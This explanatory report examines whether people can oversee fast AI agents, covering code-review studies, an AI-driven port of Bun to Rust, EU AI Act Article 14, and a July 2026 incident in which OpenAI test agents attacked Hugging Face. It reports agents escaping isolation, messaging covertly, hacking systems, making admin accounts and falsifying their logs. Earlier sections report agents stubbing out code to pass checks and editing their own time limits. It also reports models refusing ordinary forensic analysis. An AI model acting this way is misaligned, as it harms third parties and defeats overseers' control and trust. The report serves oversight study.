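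Anthropic also had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one if they were spread at random. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy, so the irreversible share may be higher in other work.

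### Right answers from a wrong method

A review can miss a mistake that is easy to undo if the result looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes such cases from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists there test whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do ordinary laboratory tasks acceptably. They set a task and let the agent run without watching it, then examine the results and the records of what it did.

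In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a small light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds of each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. Its final figures still fell within the allowed margin, so it would have passed an automatic check. The scientists found the error when they went through its steps.

If five flies move at 4, 7, 10, 12 and 17 millimetres per second, their average speed is 10. An agent that measures only the third fly gets the right answer by luck, but measuring a different fly would have given 4, 7, 12 or 17. A reviewer who checks only the final figure cannot tell this method from a correct one until it fails on other data.

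The lead researcher described another error that is even harder to see. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The program runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible, but the labels no longer match the fly's movements.

Reading the full record is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at 240 words per minute.

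Passi and Singh think watching an agent work is even harder than reviewing its work later, because the user has to understand the same large amount of information while it is still changing. They recommend showing a few signs that quickly reveal an important failure. For instance, the lead researcher used a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so if they move together, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A check like this speeds up diagnosis, but it would miss the one-frame shift.

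More detailed instructions can prevent some mistakes before the work starts. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but they cost more to run. Writing them also takes up scientists' time, and a scientist who has to spell out every step gains less from delegating the work.

The cases show that a correct-looking result can come from a bad method, but Passi and Singh don't report how many runs the laboratory examined or how often such errors occurred.

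### Missing errors and feeling sure

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often people overlook hidden errors. In its experiment, 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in two. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and let them decide when to move on.

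Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The least skilled participants fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the most skilled fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the defect.

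A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came immediately after one that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the real difference may be much smaller. Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. That feedback, practice, or both may explain the improvement.

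The experiment tested how people review finished code. There is less evidence on how well they supervise an agent while it works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) mentions several systems that did better when people could steer them than when they worked alone, but better results on ordinary tasks do not show that a person would stop a harmful action in time.

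### When reviewers fall behind

In most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the shared code. The pressure on the reviewer comes from the number of requests. Each one can wait, so the reviewer does not face the kind of deadline that an operator with an overflowing tank does.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

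Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of this rise was due to AI. In their main estimate, based on the 564 developers with enough data, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to AI. The total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

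| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automatic review | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 by April 2026. If the percentages apply to these totals, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to 99. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

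The usual signs of defects did not increase. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. Perhaps the automatic reviews worked well, or the human reviews they replaced had not caught many serious errors. But someone has to notice a defect before reversing a change, and participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues overlooked most of the hidden defects. The study by He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out defects that take longer to appear.

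The company could have let the unreviewed changes wait, and AI-written changes did take about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to completion. But the target counted completed pull requests, so waiting made it harder to meet. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

Other projects also leave much AI-written code unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. It found that humans reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and that the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of AI use. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review.

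### Porting half a million lines in 11 days

In some projects, agents write code faster than anyone could read it all. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such project. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in presenting its model well, although he also lists many things that went wrong.

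The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. The table uses an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour for a careful reader.

| | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, average for one day of the project | 48,700 | 122 hours |
| Original code, total | 535,496 | 1,339 hours |
| Lines added in the final version of the change | 1,009,272 | 2,523 hours |
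| One hour of writing at the peak rate | 78,000 | 195 hours |

The project would have needed 15 people reading eight hours a day just to read the original code as fast as it was translated, and 29 to read the new code as fast as it was produced.

Sumner mostly supervised the process instead. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. Sumner read samples of the output, and when he saw a repeated mistake, he changed the instructions for all the copies. About two minutes into one stage, for example, some copies began using commands that shelved or discarded each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later, the copies got around compile errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, so he had the reviewing copies reject such workarounds.

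Tests replaced most of the reading. Bun's existing tests were written in a third language, so they could check both the old and the new version. On one Linux system, there were more than 60,000 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. When the team first ran them on its test servers, 972 test files failed. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also compared much of the code with the original himself.

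By 8 July, he knew of 19 new faults that the translation had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. They show what tests can miss:

- One line of the original both checked a result and did necessary work. Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive, so the work stopped there, although the version for finding faults ran correctly.
- An agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.
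- One screen showed the name of a software package as "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt".

In each case, the code did what the tests checked but failed in a situation they did not cover. Tests that compare a new version with an old one can miss errors the two have in common. The translation copied a mistake from the original, and that mistake caused crashes only after the lower limit on file names made it easier to trigger. The 19 faults are only the ones people found within eight weeks.

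The project was unusually well suited to later review because it had an old version to imitate, most failures were visible, and the team could return to the old version as long as few people used the new one. Returning became harder in June, when Anthropic began to ship the new version inside Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy on his computer. By contrast, an agent that writes a new payment system has no old version to imitate, and a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover.

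### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law does not prescribe approval, watching or later review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In particular, the overseers must be able to:

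- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware that they may trust its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly, and ignore or reverse it;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

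The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it works quickly or alone.

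Unlike the American nuclear standard, Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to respond. It is therefore open to interpretation whether a stop button makes oversight effective when nobody can press it in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency stops and rollbacks will always work with agents, partly because some of their actions cannot be undone.

### Four responses to fast agents

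The least disruptive response is to keep human approval for actions with serious consequences and accept the delay. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms have independently adopted this approach. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask a person to confirm an action or change its details before it runs. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, this adds little delay. Approving 1,000 actions at 10 seconds each takes almost three hours, while spending two minutes on each of the eight irreversible ones would take 16 minutes.

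However, somebody has to recognise those eight actions in advance, and several harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful action. The reviewer also usually sees a summary instead of the action itself. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or mislead them with summaries that make harmful actions look harmless.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that people set the limits and handle exceptions, while routine work continues without them. Anthropic argues that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, but don't need to approve every action. An enforced limit works at any speed, and Knight Capital's router lacked one. People can also choose the limits in advance, when they have time to think.

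Setting limits in advance works only if the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh describe a test of the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. People must also foresee which limits they will need, and too many exceptions can overwhelm them. If 100 agents each raise one exception an hour and each exception takes 5 minutes to resolve, they create more than eight hours of decisions every hour.

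How much of an agent's work needs human review depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. The second may have needed less review because it was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

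If people cannot keep up, software could monitor the agents. Willison prefers this to constant approval requests because he doubts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will make safe decisions. When agents write 1,300 lines a minute, as Bun's did at their peak, only software can examine each line before they continue. In the Bun project, the copies of Claude that reviewed the code caught many errors in code that looked plausible and compiled cleanly.

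Willison notes that Claude Code's automatic mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. Adding a human reviewer helps only if the person catches errors that the software misses. Suppose the software misses 11 bad actions in 100 and a person misses 60. If their misses are unrelated, about 7 get past both, but if the person misses everything the software misses, all 11 do. Someone who hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads can also keep trying new versions to find one that the software misses.

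The most direct response is to slow the agents down. Passi and Singh come closest to this view, since they want deliberate points of friction where people can inspect, redirect or stop the work. Slower work gives people time for more decision cycles, and it may still finish sooner than it would by hand. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun by hand. Three people reading the new code for eight hours a day could have finished in about 105 working days, or five months. Few people can read code carefully for that long each day, though, and at four hours a day the review would have taken about ten months, almost as long as translating by hand.

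The main objection, raised in *Regulating AI Agents*, is that oversight can be so burdensome that it removes the reason for using an agent. A company that slows its agents also risks falling behind one that does not. More time does not ensure a better check either. Dissanayake's participants could take as long as they wanted on each task, yet missed six in ten of the hidden defects.

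## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: how long people took to notice and respond

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents. A coding agent usually has a user who at least looks at the finished work, but only a scoring program would check these agents' work. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

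OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the times of the main events to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and excluded its own investigation and response, so the only independent check on its account of how quickly its staff reacted is Hugging Face's records, where the two overlap.

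### A test with impossible tasks

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to turn the weakness into a working attack inside a closed environment. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters to measure the agents' full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

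The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a place to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. A person spending 10 seconds on each would need about 194 hours to read them all.

Reading the messages was more feasible than that figure suggests. They arrived over about five days, at an average of nearly ten a minute. At 10 seconds a message, two people reading around the clock could have kept up with that average, though perhaps not with the peak on 11 July. Nobody needed to read them all, because a single message would have shown that isolated agents were talking to one another.

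Working out afterwards what the agents had done took far more reading. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### From the first warning to the public disclosure

Times are in UTC, and most come from OpenAI's report. The times for the spread across Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and the last action on 13 July come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack.

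| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| about 26 May | exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | a team at OpenAI noticed both |
| 27 June | probed OpenAI's research network | on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4 to 5 July | overloaded a shared server that they had taken over | OpenAI repaired the server, then resumed testing on 7 July |
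| 8 July | reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | obtained internal data from Hugging Face | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | |
| 11 July, 22:43 | gained control of several groups of servers | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | took their last recorded action | Hugging Face had cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
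| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | were breaking into OpenAI's own systems | a monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |

The three alerts at OpenAI and the main attack all fell on weekends. The alert on 19 July came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

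OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time by ending the tests, which would have put nobody in danger. Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems, and it did not know whose agents they were. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI made contact. (The writer, Rob T. Lee, helped to write the review of the incident that he describes.)

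Chance may also have helped. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and the attack then wound down. OpenAI does not report any deliberate attempt to end it, and none of the company's staff appear to have known about it at that point.

### Eight days without an alert

The response time consists of four delays: the time until a signal exists, then until somebody sees it, then until people understand it, and then until the agents stop.

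At OpenAI, the first delay was the longest, with more than eight days between the first theft of data on 11 July and the alert on 19 July. That alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI reports no alert about the attack on Hugging Face itself.

OpenAI already had software that read AI models' written reasoning and flagged worrying passages, but it had used this mainly to watch agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less in training and testing. These agents would have been easy to catch. When one discovered the message board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

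OpenAI made that estimate itself, and its staff knew what to look for. Future agents may also be harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own records, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the cases checked. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, and OpenAI found no case where such attempts had changed the logs its monitors use.

### An alert that paged nobody

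Hugging Face's security tools reacted while the attack was under way. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through the signals and connected them into evidence of a break-in. But the system did not mark the alert as critical, so the on-call team did not get an immediate page. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the company judged it had lost valuable response time as a result.

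Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Earlier detection would also depend on recognising weak signals as part of one attack because, according to SANS, the agents' first probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation.

### People who saw the signs and misjudged them

A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI does not describe any response to this.

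On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, on-call staff had most of the important facts. They traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain why. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so a real problem is hard to tell from a false alarm.

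Staff acted faster on 5 July, after the shared server had failed. They opened an incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. They also revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's developer. The server worked again, so the fix appeared to have succeeded, but it had removed only the means the agents had already found. The impossible tasks still gave them a reason to look for others, and they had found some a day after testing resumed.

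OpenAI adds that when the repair was made, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. More time for diagnosis would have helped little unless the decision-makers had also learned what others in the company already knew.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed or failed to act on several warning signs. This seems fair, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. But the signs that mattered are easy to pick out in hindsight, and OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts its staff investigated that summer and rightly dismissed.

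After 16 July, the evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they used. OpenAI, which had the agents, did not know what they had done and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that the connection came to light almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the attacker had stolen them, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

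### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

Agents can act while people are still working on a problem. Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI's timeline does not show when somebody first read the alert, so this period includes the time responders took to see it, understand it and decide what to do.

| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 40 minutes | agents have read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
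| 3 hours 56 minutes | agents take full control of a machine outside their test environment |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | an agent creates an administrator account for itself |
| 5 hours 31 minutes | an agent solves the task the test had set it |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | responders begin stopping the tests |
| 12 hours 52 minutes | responders delete the administrator account |

OpenAI took much longer to stop everything. It had blocked new ExploitGym tests by 20 July. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work using the same family of research models, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It had no tool for halting every test of a given kind at once and is now building one.

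Ending a test also does not return what the agents have taken or reverse what they have changed. On 19 July, agents in one test regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on a server. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because benchmark code that the agents had scattered there looked so much like real attack tools.

### Machine speed or missing monitoring?

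| Delay | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Until a signal existed | over 8 days after the first theft of data | signals appeared during the attack |
| Until somebody saw it | at most 5.6 hours on 19 July | longer than necessary, because the alert paged nobody at first |
| Until people understood it | the link to ExploitGym on 19 July, the link to Hugging Face the next day | the break-in during the attack, the attackers' identity a week later |
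| Until the agents stopped | first tests on 19 July, last related model on 29 July | about 58 hours after the first theft |

OpenAI's delays had little to do with machine speed. The agents finished their attack on Hugging Face six days before the alert of 19 July, so they could have taken several days longer and still finished unnoticed. The company lacked monitoring where it was most needed, and its staff underestimated the warnings they received.

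At Hugging Face, the first theft of data came three minutes after an agent uploaded a harmful file, so only an automatic control could have prevented it. People had more time after that, because the agents took about 6.6 hours to get from their first command on a server to control of several groups of servers. A responder could have stepped in during those hours if the alert had reached one promptly.

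Hugging Face ended the agents' access about 46 hours after that first command. If the agents had worked at less than a seventh of their actual speed, the same response would have come before they controlled several groups of servers. With faster paging, the company might have stopped them before that point even at their actual speed. The agents' pace in the later stages of the attack was manageable, and the speed mismatch arose because monitoring was missing.

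Speed also made the attack harder to understand. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. Most achieved nothing, but investigators had to separate them from the few that succeeded. The company used AI to do this in hours instead of days. It first tried models run by other companies, but they refused to analyse attack commands, so it lost some time and had to switch to a model it could run itself.

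MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes that a skilled human attacker might have found the same weaknesses, but the agents could try more routes and persisted more after failures. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reports OpenAI president Greg Brockman's remark that models now have so many capabilities that people can lose track of any one of them. If so, staff may underestimate a warning even when they read it in time.

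### Half an hour to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it pages somebody at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, somewhat like an automatic halt on a stock exchange.

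With the half-hour limit on diagnosis, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03 on 19 July, even if the notification had taken the full 30 minutes. This would have been an hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the stored secrets.

The rule also reverses the default applied on 27 June, when staff investigated and let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Staff must now stop a test unless they can show that nothing is wrong. This makes sense when a needless pause does far less harm than letting a real attack continue. The same reasoning applies to disconnecting Knight Capital's router.

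False alarms could still undermine the rule. Investigating a hundred serious but false alerts a day would take up to 50 hours, or more than six people's working days. People who find that nearly every alert is false may also become slower to respond, as Kerstholt's students did. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for its new monitoring.

### The Medicare portal and the incident of 20 September

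OpenAI agents had also accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of this only in August, at least 44 days later, and reported it to the government on 10 September. The delay between the access and its discovery was therefore much longer than in the Hugging Face case. The agents' speed can hardly have mattered, since OpenAI would have missed the visit whether it lasted ten seconds or ten hours.

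There was also a delay of at least ten days, and perhaps as long as 40, between learning of the access and telling those affected. OpenAI, however, told Hugging Face the day it found the connection.

OpenAI acted more decisively after an incident on 20 September. As the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. In June, its staff had let a test continue after finding similar signs. OpenAI seems to have lowered its threshold for stopping, but its new network restrictions had not held.

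The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Both causes may have contributed.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. In August, it announced another pause, of two weeks, in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

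In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI has said it will resume the training it paused in September only when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place.
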